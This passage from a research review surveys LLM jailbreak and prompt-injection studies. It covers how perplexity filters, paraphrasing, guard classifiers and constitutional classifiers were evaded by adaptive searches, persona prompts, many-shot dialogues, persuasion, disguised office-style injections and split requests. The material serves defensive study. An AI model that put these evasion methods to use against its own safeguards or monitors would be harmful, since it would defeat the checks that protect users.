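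The adapted attack put predictable everyday prose in front of the prompt to lower its average perplexity. Nearly all the attack prompts then had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions. The combined defense, which had stopped every attack, now stopped none on one model, 6.7% on Vicuna and 24.2% on Llama 2. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could handle this attack. That is slightly too strong, because a filter could also flag unusually predictable text, though it would then flag ordinary prose that people paste in. A windowed filter, which scores short stretches of text separately, is a better answer because the suffix itself was as unpredictable as before.

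They also broke paraphrasing, using prompts that got the paraphraser to reproduce the suffix unchanged. The defense's success rate dropped from nearly 100% to between 10.2% and 37.5%, depending on the model. The attackers did not need access to the paraphraser's parameters, although Jain and colleagues had thought that lacking this access would make such an attack difficult.

That left the windowed filter, the one that GCG with a perplexity term had mostly failed to pass. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, returned to it with a larger set of attacks and a simpler measure of perplexity. Their filter uses no neural network. It counts how often each pair of neighboring tokens, or bigram, occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. For a window of eight tokens, the score is

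$$\mathrm{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{C(w_{n-1})}{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}\right)^{1/7}$$

where $C(w_{n-1}, w_n)$ is the count of the pair and $C(w_{n-1})$ the count of its first token. They add one to every pair's count so that an unseen pair does not make the score infinite. The filter blocks a prompt if any window scores above 38,276. Roughly speaking, this happens when each token follows the one before it less than once in 38,276 times, on average. The threshold is lenient, and 99.9% of ordinary instructions pass.

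A table of counts is useful for research because it gives the same score whichever model is under attack, takes almost no compute, and lets anyone look up which token pairs caused a high score. Longer token sequences worked worse because so many of them never occur even in a trillion tokens of normal text.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to this filter, including GCG and PAIR. The strongest is a random search, which surrounds the request with a hand-written template and tries random changes to a suffix, keeping those that make an agreeable reply more likely. BEAST builds its suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. The fifth, by Liu and colleagues, is also called AutoDAN but is a different attack, which mutates and recombines human-written jailbreaks. All five were adapted in much the same way, by having the search discard candidates that failed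 the filter. Unlike with a perplexity term in the loss, being more readable than the filter requires does not improve a candidate's score.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

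*Average attack success rates over ten models and 300 harmful requests, from Boreiko and colleagues.*

The filter appeared to solve the problem of random search when it was tested only on existing attack strings (second column of results). When the attacker knew about the filter (third column), it lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points. The drop was larger on some models. On the smaller Llama 2, for example, random search's success rate fell from 82% to 63%.

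The table is also evidence against the idea that such filters push attackers toward fluent text. The three attacks at the bottom produce relatively natural prompts by design, and the filter hardly affected them, but they succeeded much less often than adapted random search. If this filter blocked an attacker's random search, the attacker would do better to adapt the search than to switch to a fluent method.

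The adapted suffixes were still not fluent. On Llama 2, the original suffixes contained many pairs of tokens that never occur in the trillion-token collection. Adaptation shifted them toward common pairs, in proportions closer to those of ordinary instructions, and their bigram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the bigram filter's threshold. But their median perplexity measured by Llama 2 itself was 56,338. That is less than a tenth of the original figure but more than ten times the threshold of 5,000 that Boreiko and colleagues used for a filter based on Llama 2's own probabilities. Common pairs don't necessarily form a sentence, and the search stopped improving the text as soon as it passed the filter.

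On Llama 3.1, a newer model, the random search suffixes consisted largely of common pairs before the attack was adapted to the filter. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the model's developers may have trained it against gibberish attacks. If so, safety training can push attacks toward more natural text even without a filter.

They also ran the random search against a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own probabilities, which is much closer to the filter of 2023. With 50 requests, the success rates were as follows:

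| Filter | Success rate of adapted random search | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Bigram | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2's perplexity, in windows | 62% | 6.8 |

The finding that an optimizer could not satisfy both goals therefore applied only to the optimizers of 2023. The language-model filter did considerably increase the computation an attack required, but Boreiko and colleagues think this gives a false sense of security, since attackers with enough computation succeed just as often.

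That may be too dismissive. A sevenfold increase in work matters to an attacker who has to run a new search for every request, though not to one who copies a finished suffix.

A stricter threshold would stop more attacks. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the bigram threshold so that 95% of ordinary text passed instead of 99.9%, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. But a prompt contains many windows, so well over 5% of harmless prompts could have at least one that fails the threshold. At the lenient setting, the filter already blocked 38% of test requests in French and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% of the same requests in English. Suffixes adapted on Llama 2 also transferred well to most of the six larger models tested, so an attacker would not necessarily need access to the model behind the filter.

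### Fluent on average, and fluent throughout

Whether a prompt counts as fluent depends on how finely the filter checks it. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score every run of ten consecutive tokens in a prompt and took the highest score. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. It stopped nearly all attacks by GCG and random search, neither of which they had adapted to the filter.

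The filter also stopped many attacks that read fairly well. The success rate of Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN fell from 94.3% to zero on Mistral, an open-weight model. AutoDAN's long, readable template keeps the average perplexity low, but some stretches are odd enough to trigger the filter. On Vicuna, PAIR fell from 66.0% to 18.9%, and TAP, a related method that explores several lines of rewriting at once, fell from 70.0% to 14.5%. Both tend to produce long prompts, which are more likely to contain a stretch unusual enough to trigger the filter.

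LatentBreak is an attack designed to leave no such stretches. It adds no suffix or template and replaces words of the request with near-synonyms, choosing those that bring the model's internal representation of the prompt closer to its representation of harmless prompts. A second model checks that the meaning stays the same. Most of these attacks passed the filter:

| Model | Plain request, no filter | LatentBreak, no filter | LatentBreak, with filter |
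|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 17.0% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| Vicuna | 34.0% | 74.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 28.3% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 10.7% | 8.2% |

*Attack success rates on 159 harmful requests, from Mura and colleagues.*

This is a large sacrifice on the better defended models, where random search succeeded on 91.2% of requests for Llama 3 and 57.9% for Llama 2 when there was no filter. LatentBreak also needs access to the model's internal activations, and Mura and colleagues did not test whether its prompts work on other models. Whether such trade-offs leave attackers stronger overall depends on more than the success rate.

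### Fluent but still fragile

An attack can also pass a perplexity filter but fail against a defense that exploits a different artifact. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks on Llama 3 behind a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM's random edits and paraphrasing. One of them, COLD-Attack, includes a term for fluency in its objective.

| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Random edits | Paraphrasing |
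|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

*Attack success rates on Llama 3, from Xiu and colleagues.*

COLD-Attack kept most of its success against the perplexity filter but almost none against the other two defenses, and it did worse than GCG's gibberish against paraphrasing. A search chose the tokens in its 20-token suffixes for their effect on the model, with the constraint that the text read well. If that effect depends on the exact words rather than their meaning, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning will destroy it. PAIR's prompts, which rely more on meaning, lost a smaller share of their success to SmoothLLM in Robey and colleagues' tests. Improbable text and dependence on exact wording are therefore separate artifacts, and an attacker who removes the first may keep the second.

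Xiu and colleagues' attack appears to remove both. Its suffixes on Llama 3 averaged about three tokens, and the researchers attribute its results to the suffixes being short, coherent phrases that keep their meaning when reworded. GCG optimizes toward one fixed opening phrase, whereas this attack repeatedly samples the model's replies and optimizes toward the most harmful and relevant one, so its target is something the model is already fairly likely to write.

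COLD-Attack's scores of 98% and 99% may overstate how often harmful answers got through. The attack can retry for up to 30 rounds, so some of its successes may come from repeated attempts rather than the suffix. The scoring is also generous. Xiu and colleagues rate each reply from 0 to 1 on harmfulness, which has a weight of 0.4, and on relevance, usefulness, coherence and not refusing, which have weights of 0.15 each. A total of 0.6 counts as a success, so a completely harmless reply with full marks on the other four would pass. They scored every attack the same way, so the contrast between COLD-Attack's results against the different defenses still stands.

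## Did these filters cause persona-based and many-shot jailbreaks?

These filters mostly did not cause persona-based or many-shot jailbreaks. Persona attacks were circulating before GCG existed. Many-shot attacks, which fill a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying, became practical when developers let their models accept longer prompts. The clearest case of an attack developed in response to filters is AutoDAN, which Zhu and colleagues designed to pass perplexity filters.

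| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2023 | First "Do Anything Now" persona prompt in a large collection of shared prompts |
| July 2023 | GCG |
| August and September 2023 | First two papers on perplexity filters |
| October 2023 | PAIR and AutoDAN |
| November 2023 | A new version of GPT-3.5 resists most known persona prompts |
| January 2024 | Persuasion-based prompts |
| April 2024 | Many-shot jailbreaking |

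*Papers appear under the date of their first release.*

Persona prompts appeared before perplexity filters were published, so the published filters can't have been their origin. Timing can't show whether the filters led to attacks from October 2023 onward, so the inventors' stated reasons matter more for those.

### Persona prompts

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts included 1,405 jailbreaks, most of which users of those platforms had labeled as jailbreaks. The earliest large family asks ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character who doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Its first example dates from 8 January 2023, more than six months before GCG.

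Eleven families of similarly worded jailbreaks had at least nine members each. Ten first appeared before GCG, and the last first appeared on 16 August 2023, shortly before the first paper on perplexity filters. These dates are the earliest sightings in one collection, so the families may be older.

Nobody interviewed the people who wrote these prompts, but the wording suggests they were trying to get around a model's training to refuse. The typical DAN prompt keeps insisting that the character can ignore OpenAI's content policy. Most of the writers also seem to have been amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once. An amateur with a ChatGPT account can't run GCG, which needs the model's gradients, but can write a story.

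The mix of prompts did change during 2023. The DAN family disappeared from the collection after October, and Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI kept patching against it. The next major family, which tells ChatGPT that it is running in a special developer mode, averaged 934 tokens per prompt, compared with 426 for DAN. Across all jailbreaks, average length peaked in June, September and November, the months in which OpenAI released ChatGPT updates with better security. Longer prompts did not succeed significantly more often, so although the timing looks like selection pressure from model updates, the extra length may only reflect what people tried.

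### The safeguard that persona prompts met

Shen and colleagues also ran prompts from the eleven families on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak succeeded about 41% of the time on all three versions. OpenAI had apparently made the model better at resisting known jailbreaks without making it stricter about the questions themselves.

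The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came inside one of the blocked prompts. This was an artifact-based defense by the test of putting a harmless request in a jailbreak's format, and a company had deployed it in a product used by millions. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard, which might have been a separate filter or a result of further training.

The safeguard was probably not a perplexity filter, because typing errors make text less predictable, yet adding them helped the attacks get through. It therefore gave attackers no particular reason to become more fluent. The most effective jailbreak succeeded 47.7% of the time in its original wording, 85.7% with errors in a tenth of its words, and about 70% when a language model paraphrased it. Averaged over all the prompts, typing errors and paraphrasing did about equally well, with success rates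 between 27% and 39%.

### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR on 12 October 2023, about six weeks after the first paper on perplexity filters. Filters could have been a cause given that timing, but the reasons Chao and colleagues give are mostly about labor and access. Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time and creativity, while attacks like GCG need hundreds of thousands of queries and produce text that people can't interpret. Chao and colleagues wanted an automatic attack that needed only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

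After each failed attempt, the model that rewrites PAIR's prompts receives the target's answer and a judge's verdict on it. The standard setup runs 30 conversations between this model and the target in parallel, each for up to three rounds, so it sends the target at most 90 queries.

Even with no filter in place, an attacker might well have preferred PAIR to GCG. Against Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds on average, cost about three cents and needed no graphics processor, while GCG took 1.8 hours and 72 gigabytes of graphics memory. PAIR also succeeded on more of the harmful requests, 88% compared with 56% for GCG. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) attributes the rise of black-box attacks partly to the hardware that gradient-based attacks require.

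Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, but only on prompts that PAIR had already found by attacking undefended models. The filter lowered PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81% on Vicuna and from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5. PAIR probably wouldn't have lost two thirds of its successes on GPT-3.5 if they had designed it to get past such filters. They revised the paper in July 2024, so the reasons it now gives may differ somewhat from those in the first version.

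PAIR does depend on a language model that can write persuasive prompts and learn from failures, but a more capable model isn't always better at this. Mixtral, an open-weight model, achieved the 88% on Vicuna, while GPT-3.5 reached 69% as the attacker, perhaps because its own safety training interfered. Chao and colleagues gave the attacker model three approaches: role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna, so the automated attack did best with the kind of prompt that Reddit users had been sharing since January.

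### Persuasion

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (January 2024), Zeng, Lin and colleagues gave a different reason for studying fluent attacks. They argued that safety research had concentrated on algorithms written by experts and had overlooked the millions of ordinary users who talk to models in everyday language. They listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as citing an authority or appealing to emotion, and trained GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using each one.

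| Attack | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 68% | 86% | 88% | 0% |
| PAIR | 30% | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| GCG | 16% | 86% | 0% | 4% |

*Share of 50 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, from Zeng and colleagues. The persuasion attack had up to three runs through all 40 techniques.*

Filters had some influence on this work. Zeng and colleagues complained that defenses often assume attack prompts are gibberish, and they left perplexity filters out of their tests because their prompts read like ordinary text. But they presented this assumption as a weakness in existing defenses, and they chose persuasion because ordinary people use it.

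They also suggest that refusal training had made gibberish less useful. GCG failed completely on GPT-4, they think because of safety measures that OpenAI probably added after GCG was published. They think Meta may have trained Llama 2 to resist algorithmic attacks, but that training can't have targeted GCG itself, because Meta released Llama 2 shortly before GCG appeared. If they are right about GPT-4, training against gibberish could push attackers toward fluent text much as a filter would. Boreiko and colleagues suspected something similar in Llama 3.1.

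Fluent attacks may also work better on more capable models. Persuasive prompts jailbroke GPT-4 sooner than GPT-3.5, perhaps because GPT-4 understood the arguments better. An attacker who noticed this would have a reason to use ordinary language even if there were no filters.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A many-shot attack arranges its examples as a long fictional dialogue and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as newly feasible because of longer context windows, the limits on how much text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's accompanying post, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and that some held a million or more by April 2024.

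On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests for things like violent or deceptive content, while 256 worked consistently. The longest of these prompts had about 70,000 tokens. If that was the length with 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have held only about 15. But Llama 2, which had a window of 4,096 tokens, still gave the harmful answers when the examples were short yes-or-no questions about personality.

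The number of examples matters because models learn from patterns in their prompts. With $n$ examples, Anil and colleagues found that

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response})] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side falls as the harmful response becomes more likely. $C$ sets the starting point, $\alpha$ determines how quickly more examples help, and $K$ is the value the curve approaches. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and $K$ were 0, quadrupling the number of examples would halve the left side. The same kind of curve describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples, and larger models tended to learn faster.

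Safety training made short prompts less likely to work but did not reduce $\alpha$, so a long enough prompt still worked. Refusal training helps explain why the attack needs so many examples, and longer context windows explain why attackers can now supply them. In 2023, researchers had already studied versions with a few examples. Anthropic expected others to discover the long version soon because long contexts were getting so much attention, and gave this as one reason for publishing.

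This account doesn't involve perplexity filters. Anil and colleagues even tried adding GCG suffixes to the examples, which would have made the prompts easier for such a filter to catch. They did worry that a monitoring system could look for a different artifact, the repeated turns of dialogue, so they tried swapping the speakers' labels, translating the dialogue and using "Question" and "Answer" as labels. The attack still worked, and these changes seemed to make it more effective.

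An attacker can easily change the labels in a many-shot prompt but still needs the examples, although combining the attack with another jailbreak reduces the number needed. The need for examples may make many-shot attacks easier to detect than most fluent ones. Anthropic reports that classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

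### Was there a filter to select anything?

Perplexity filters could have changed which attacks people used only if companies ran them and attackers were already using gibberish. The little direct evidence available suggests that neither was common.

Chao and colleagues tried GCG suffixes that worked on Vicuna on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The suffixes succeeded 57% of the time, but only 1% of the time once the researchers added their own perplexity filter. OpenAI therefore can't have been running an effective filter of this kind on the interface the researchers used, even though the method had been public since August.

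This was the same version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the persona prompts in Shen and colleagues' test. Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular human-written templates on it, and these succeeded 20% of the time on average. The comparison favors GCG, since its suffixes had already worked on another model. Still, the defense OpenAI deployed seems to have stopped many fluent prompts while letting a lot of gibberish through.

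A later study gives weak evidence about whether other companies used perplexity filters. In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) tested three defenses that they describe as widely adopted in research and practice: instructions that tell the model to put safety first, the guard classifier Llama Guard, and SmoothLLM. They mention perplexity filters only in their review of earlier work. But they chose one example from each of three categories, so leaving perplexity filters out of the tests doesn't show that nobody used them.

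*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) excluded GCG and similar attacks because they were less prevalent, expensive to run and required expertise. If few people outside research were using gibberish suffixes, filters against them could have pushed few attackers toward other methods.

### How jailbreaks in the wild changed

Piet and colleagues studied human-written jailbreaks from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The change was gradual enough that a detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed only 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Much of the dataset reflects votes on a website for sharing jailbreaks, so it measures which prompts people recommended more than which ones they used. The researchers also excluded optimized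 suffixes, so the data can't show whether fluent prompts replaced them.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined a much larger collection of over two million chatbot conversations. It compared successful jailbreaks, failed attempts and normal conversations in a sample of about 104,000, using 12 measures of complexity. One was how well a small language model could predict the text, which is essentially what a perplexity filter measures. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. The other three found differences in length, variety of vocabulary and how well the text could be compressed. In the one dataset with a long enough record, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time.

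Creo and colleagues take this as evidence against an escalating arms race. It also fits the idea that gibberish was never common. But they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt whenever an automated classifier rated the user's text as toxic. An insult would count even if the user wanted nothing forbidden, while a polite persona prompt or a calmly worded harmful request with a GCG suffix might not. The study is therefore better evidence about rude users than about people trying to get past safeguards.

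Public collections can also miss jailbreaks that users try to keep from spreading. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost jailbreaks, so that companies wouldn't notice them. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Discord was the first known source of 42.9% of the jailbreaks that *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked across online communities. A shift in the prompts that researchers can see may therefore partly reflect where attackers choose to share them.

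### The audit of August 2026

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. For the single-prompt tests, they used 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. Two of the defenses were new variations on SmoothLLM's vote. Self-denoised smoothing hides some words and has the model fill them in, while semantic smoothing rewords the prompt. A third defense, the sequential monitor, checks a conversation for growing signs of harm, so they tested it on attacks that spread a request over four messages.

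| Defense | Records | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 600 | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 1,800 | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 600 | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 1,200 | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Sequential monitor, four-message attacks | 6,000 | 42.1% |

*All 13,800 records in the audit by Pratap and colleagues. The last row uses different attacks and is not comparable with the others.*

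None of the defenses against single prompts helped much on average. The choice of model mattered far more. With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. The sequential monitor raised no alarm in 88% of the conversations in which an attack succeeded.

The perplexity filter detected none of the 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. Those records cover only 100 different prompts, each tested on six models at five threshold settings. Pratap and colleagues also defined the attacks they studied as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range. Prompts chosen to fit that definition were almost certain to pass the filter, so the result doesn't show what share of jailbreaks in circulation would pass.

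The smaller differences in the table may be noise. A filter that detects nothing shouldn't change how a model answers, yet the attack success rate fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 with the filter and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma. Another rule, based on token ratios, might explain Phi-4's fall but not Gemma's rise. Under SmoothLLM, Phi-4's rate rose from 24% to 38%, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the defense weakened the model. But this 14-point rise is barely larger than the 13-point fall with a filter that detected nothing.

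The audit also can't show that filters drove attackers toward fluent text, because Pratap and colleagues gathered their prompts from more than 40 public sources and did not adapt them to any of the defenses.

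## How do attackers respond when the detector reads meaning?

A guard classifier could avoid the weaknesses of a perplexity filter by judging a text's purpose. Developers usually build one by training a language model on examples labeled as attacks or as harmless. The training rewards any feature that separates the two groups, even one unrelated to purpose. If most of the attacks contain the word "ignore", the classifier may learn to look for that word, which would make it an artifact-based defense by accident.

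### Learning what past attacks looked like

Much of the evidence for this comes from prompt injection detectors. To find words that might mislead them, *InjecGuard* (2024) ranked words by frequency in malicious texts and separately in harmless ones, then picked the words whose ranks differed most. Language models then wrote harmless sentences using these words. Guard classifiers mistook such sentences for attacks, so the words alone could trigger a detection.

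Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, ran a harder test with harmless prompts on security topics, taken from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data (1 means that it catches every attack and raises no false alarms) still flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim also trained three detectors of their own and found no threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts. The lowest false-positive rates were 23% and 28% for two small neural language models, and 24% for a method that only weighs how often words occur. If the neural models had learned to recognize an attacker's purpose, they should have clearly beaten the word-frequency method.

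These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rates are much higher than a service would see in normal use. When Shire and Kim added harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts built the same way but stayed common on the prompts from public collections. The detectors seem to have learned what the new examples looked like, too.

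A classifier that has learned what past attacks look like will also miss new ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests. It blocked 50% when a template split up the request, 20% when the request was wrapped in code, and 12% when it was in a standard character encoding. The harm requested was the same each time, and the disguise that looked least like language worked best. These figures cover only the classifier, though, and an attacker also needs the model to decode the request and answer it.

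### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The attacks in those tests were fixed in advance, but in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defenses add protective instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others run a separate detector or a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

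The attacks came from four families:

- Gradient-based search works much like GCG.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks, and training makes it more likely to propose the kinds that score well.
- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, using feedback from the defended system, and the program keeps the most promising.
- In the human attacks, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

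For each defense, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although the papers that introduced the defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the defenses were detectors. Three are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as email and scheduling and encounters planted text meant to make it do something else.

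| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

*Attack success rates and usefulness with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, from Nasr and colleagues.*

The first row shows that even without a detector, the adaptive search succeeded far more often than the fixed attack, so much of the gap between the two columns comes from a stronger attack and not from adaptation to the detector. With PIGuard, an attack that otherwise always succeeded failed 29% of the time. But the assistant also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, because detectors like PIGuard flag a lot of harmless text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still resist the attack at all at an acceptable false-positive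 rate. On the other hand, their search received each detector's confidence score, which real attackers often can't see.

The human results are harder to interpret. For each defense in the competition, participants attacked the same task with and without it, without being told which was which. In nine of 12 comparisons involving PromptGuard or Protect AI, a larger share of submissions succeeded when the detector was on. With one version of Gemini, the share rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. A detector that blocks text can't make the same submission more likely to work, so participants must have submitted different prompts in the two conditions. The competition rewarded short prompts, so people had a reason to keep resubmitting trimmed versions of attacks that already worked. The share of successful submissions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a defense was to beat. At least one person succeeded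 in every scenario.

### Injections that read like office text

Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary workplace messages, presenting the attacker's task as a company policy, a note from an event organizer or a routine logging step. Nasr and colleagues point out that a detector could not flag such text, especially out of context, without flagging many more harmless messages.

Attackers can hide the harm of a prompt injection from a detector that reads meaning, because the injected text can request an ordinary action. Sending an email or deleting a file is harmful only if the user didn't want it, and a detector that receives only the planted text has no information about what the user wanted. Someone seeking weapon instructions can't hide the harm this way, because the answer is dangerous whoever asks for it.

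It isn't clear that the detectors pushed the attacks toward this style. A language model wrote the attacks in the search, so they were probably readable from the start, like PAIR's. The published example of a successful attack on undefended Gemini is already disguised as an administrative task. The search's attempts also included encodings, foreign languages, program code and fake system logs, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among them.

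*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) tested the same weakness in AI agents that browse websites. The attacks were pop-ups resembling everyday sign-in and verification notices. The harmful part was the button's destination, which does not appear in a screenshot, so a defense that checks only screenshots cannot detect it. An optimizer revised each notice for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defense. The attacks achieved their final goal about 92% of the time, averaged over 10 defense setups for agents that work from screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements.

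This test required the notices to look harmless, so it shows that ordinary text is enough to beat these defenses, but not that attackers would choose it over stranger text.

### Defenses that change nothing

Nasr and colleagues also report evidence against the idea that defenses reshape attacks. For defenses that only add instructions or markings to the prompt, they found no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without the defense.

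Attackers probably had no reason to change because two of these defenses stopped almost no attacks. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search succeeded 100% of the time with no defense, 99% with the markings and 95% with the repeated request.

Nasr and colleagues do not report how many attacks of each type succeeded, so they might have missed a modest shift between types. They also report their finding only for defenses based on prompting. A detector that blocks a large share of attacks could still change which types succeed.

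### Classifiers trained on a description of harm

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a defense that starts from a definition of harm instead of a collection of attacks. The team at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals.

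A language model then generated requests and answers in every category. To add variety, the researchers had both harmless and harmful examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. This weakens the link between style and label that misled the injection detectors, because a classifier that flags everything in the style of a jailbreak will misclassify many of its training examples.

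The system has two classifiers, which are themselves language models. One checks the prompt. The other checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and after each token $x_t$ it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Whatever the prompt looks like, the answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. The second classifier therefore looks for something close to a conserved feature, and it can catch a GCG or many-shot attack without recognizing either technique.

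Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly any question in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people made serious attempts, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none found one. This version of the detector was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An updated version, with rules about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

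The testers tried many kinds of attack, including persona prompts, prompts with a few examples, and encodings. In the highest-scoring reports, they mostly either reworded the questions until they looked harmless or drew out very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader because of their length. The successful attacks did not include many-shot attacks or another well-known universal jailbreak, both of which work on models without these classifiers and do not hide the harmful request. This is good evidence of selection pressure, since the classifiers made a whole class of attacks fail and left mainly those that hid what they were asking for.

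Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the testers' prompts to a model with no safety training, which should answer anything. Its answers were harmful enough to count as successes only about 16% of the time. The researchers think this is because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. These attackers did move toward natural, innocent-looking text, but in doing so they gave up some of the harmful content they wanted.

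Results were different in a public demonstration in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers, which produce unnatural text, as well as role-play and replacing telltale words with innocent ones, which usually produce fluent text. Anthropic does not say how often people used each.

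The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a real service could update its classifiers and investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

### Splitting and disguising

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes two general weaknesses found in further testing. Testers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through a longer, harmless text, so the classifier that checked prompts did not recognize the request. They also got the model to disguise its answers, sometimes in ways that nobody could understand without the prompt, and the classifier that checked answers was not given the prompt. Such attacks often make the model's answers worse.

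Both methods exploit the fact that one classifier checks the prompt and the other checks the answer. Each text looks harmless by itself, and the attack is apparent only when the two are read together.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. If the prompt sets up a code word, the classifier has both its definition and its use. Scattered pieces also become easier to catch, because the model often puts them back together when it starts to answer. This required no new kind of training, since the existing prompt classifier already worked well when given the whole exchange.

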